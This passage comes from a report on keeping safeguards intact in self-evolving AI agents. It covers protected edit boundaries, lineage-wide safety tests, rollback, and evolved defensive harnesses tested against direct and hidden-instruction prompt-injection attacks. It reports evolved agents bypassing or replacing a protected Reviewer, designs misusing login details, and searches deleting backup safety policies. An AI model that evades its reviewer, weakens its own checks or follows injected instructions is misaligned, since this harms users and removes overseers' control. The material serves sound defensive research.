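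### Ways to keep a boundary

The most direct protection is to mark what the search may edit. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving algorithms, comments mark the blocks that the language model may rewrite, and the rest of the program stays unchanged. To enforce this boundary, the program that runs the search should insert each new block into its own clean copy of the file. This approach suits a Reviewer well because its prompt and the code that enforces its verdict can go outside the editable blocks.

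Fixed text doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, though. An editable block might never call the protected Reviewer, or might replace the function at run time, as Gödel Agent does with its own functions. The surrounding instructions can also affect behaviour. So and colleagues ran GEPA, a program that evolves prompts, three times. Every run kept all the safety rules word for word, but two of the final designs misused login details when they ran on a weaker model. In the deletion experiments, freezing the safety text did preserve the margin. Even if an edit bypasses the Reviewer, a monitor outside the workflow, as described earlier, can still block any command that the Reviewer hasn't approved.

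Checks across a whole lineage address gradual weakening. The program keeps the seed's results on a fixed set of safety tests and compares every new design with those as well as with its parent's. If a design may score at most 3 points below the seed, losses of 3 points per generation can't add up to 30 over ten generations. For overlapping safeguards, the program can also remove each one in turn from a copy of the design and test whether the others still prevent the harm. In work by So and colleagues, this preserved the margin but required 30 extra runs for each safeguard removed.

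*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that safeguards on accepting updates cut the share of harmful ones, meaning those that made the agent perform worse, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of real improvements that the system missed from zero to 16.5%. Results at the time of selection agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time both with and without the safeguards, so the safeguards made the system more cautious but no better at identifying which updates would help on new tasks.

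Rollback limits the damage when these checks come too late. If a safeguard has declined steadily over 80 successive archived versions, engineers can find the last acceptable one in about seven tests by halving the range each time. They also have to remove other branches that inherited the fault. But restoring an old design doesn't restore the backups that a newer one deleted. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) makes the same point about rollback in general, and recommends separate authorisation, and physical or spending limits, for actions with serious consequences. It also recommends that the ability to create a tool never by itself give an agent permission to use it.

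### Searching for better safeguards

Selection can also favor safeguards if the search scores them on what they prevent. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evolves the protective layer around a fixed model. Each candidate combines written policies for the models with code that can allow, rewrite or block a tool call. The attacks are either direct, where the user asks for something harmful, or indirect, where someone hides instructions in a file or message the agent reads.

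They ran a separate search for each combination of five models and three domains (a file system, finance and telecoms), and tested the results on held-out tasks.

| Average over 15 combinations | No defence | Evolved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeed | 50.9% | 12.6% |
| Indirect attacks that succeed | 40.4% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary tasks solved | 83.1% | 79.8% |

The average success rate across both kinds of attack fell from 45.6% to 10.0%, while utility fell by 3.3 points. Progent, an existing defence that was the same for every model and domain, stopped about as many attacks, but agents using it solved only 56.4% of ordinary tasks. Some results were much weaker than the average. With DeepSeek V4-Flash in the file system, 74.3% of direct attacks still succeeded, down from 94.3%.

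Many of the evolved checks compare an action with the user's request. In one finance test, hidden text changed an order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The safeguards never detected the text, but they blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

A search like this can easily cheat by accident. If every attack in the search set copies data into a file with the same name, a rule that blocks the name stops them all, and an attacker can evade it by choosing another name. Running the same tests again can't expose the flaw. Li and colleagues therefore add a reviewing step, the Criticizer, before any candidate earns a score:

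1. The Criticizer receives the candidate and a description of the domain. It doesn't get the test tasks, earlier results or the designer's reasoning.
2. For each rule, it looks for cheap ways around it that keep the attacker's purpose, such as renaming a file, moving the content, rewording an instruction or using an equivalent tool.
3. If a rule depends on a literal detail that the domain description doesn't justify, the candidate goes back to the designer for revision.

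When Li and colleagues repeated three of the searches without this step, the chosen safeguards did as well or better on the search set. But on held-out tasks, their score (utility minus attack success) was 19.5 points lower on average. A blind audit also found more than twice as many rules tied to literal details of the benchmark.

The domain description, the evaluator and certain components of the system are still fixed, and a first check rejects any candidate that modifies those components. The search can therefore rewrite the safeguards but can't change their purpose. Evolving safeguards also doesn't always improve every aspect of safety. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), updating an agent's safety skills while its model was also training made the agent more useful under attack on one benchmark but considerably weakened its handling of malicious requests.

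EvoSafeHarness also deletes safeguards. In the telecoms search for the model Kimi-K2.5, the search removed a general safety policy because it lowered utility by 10 points and stopped no attack that the more precise checks didn't already stop. Li and colleagues regard such deletions as a strength, because a few general rules can cover attacks that many narrow ones would miss. But So and colleagues found that tests of the offspring don't reveal this kind of deletion. The old policy may have been a useful backup in case one of the precise checks failed, and the only way to find out is to switch off each check in turn and run the attacks again.
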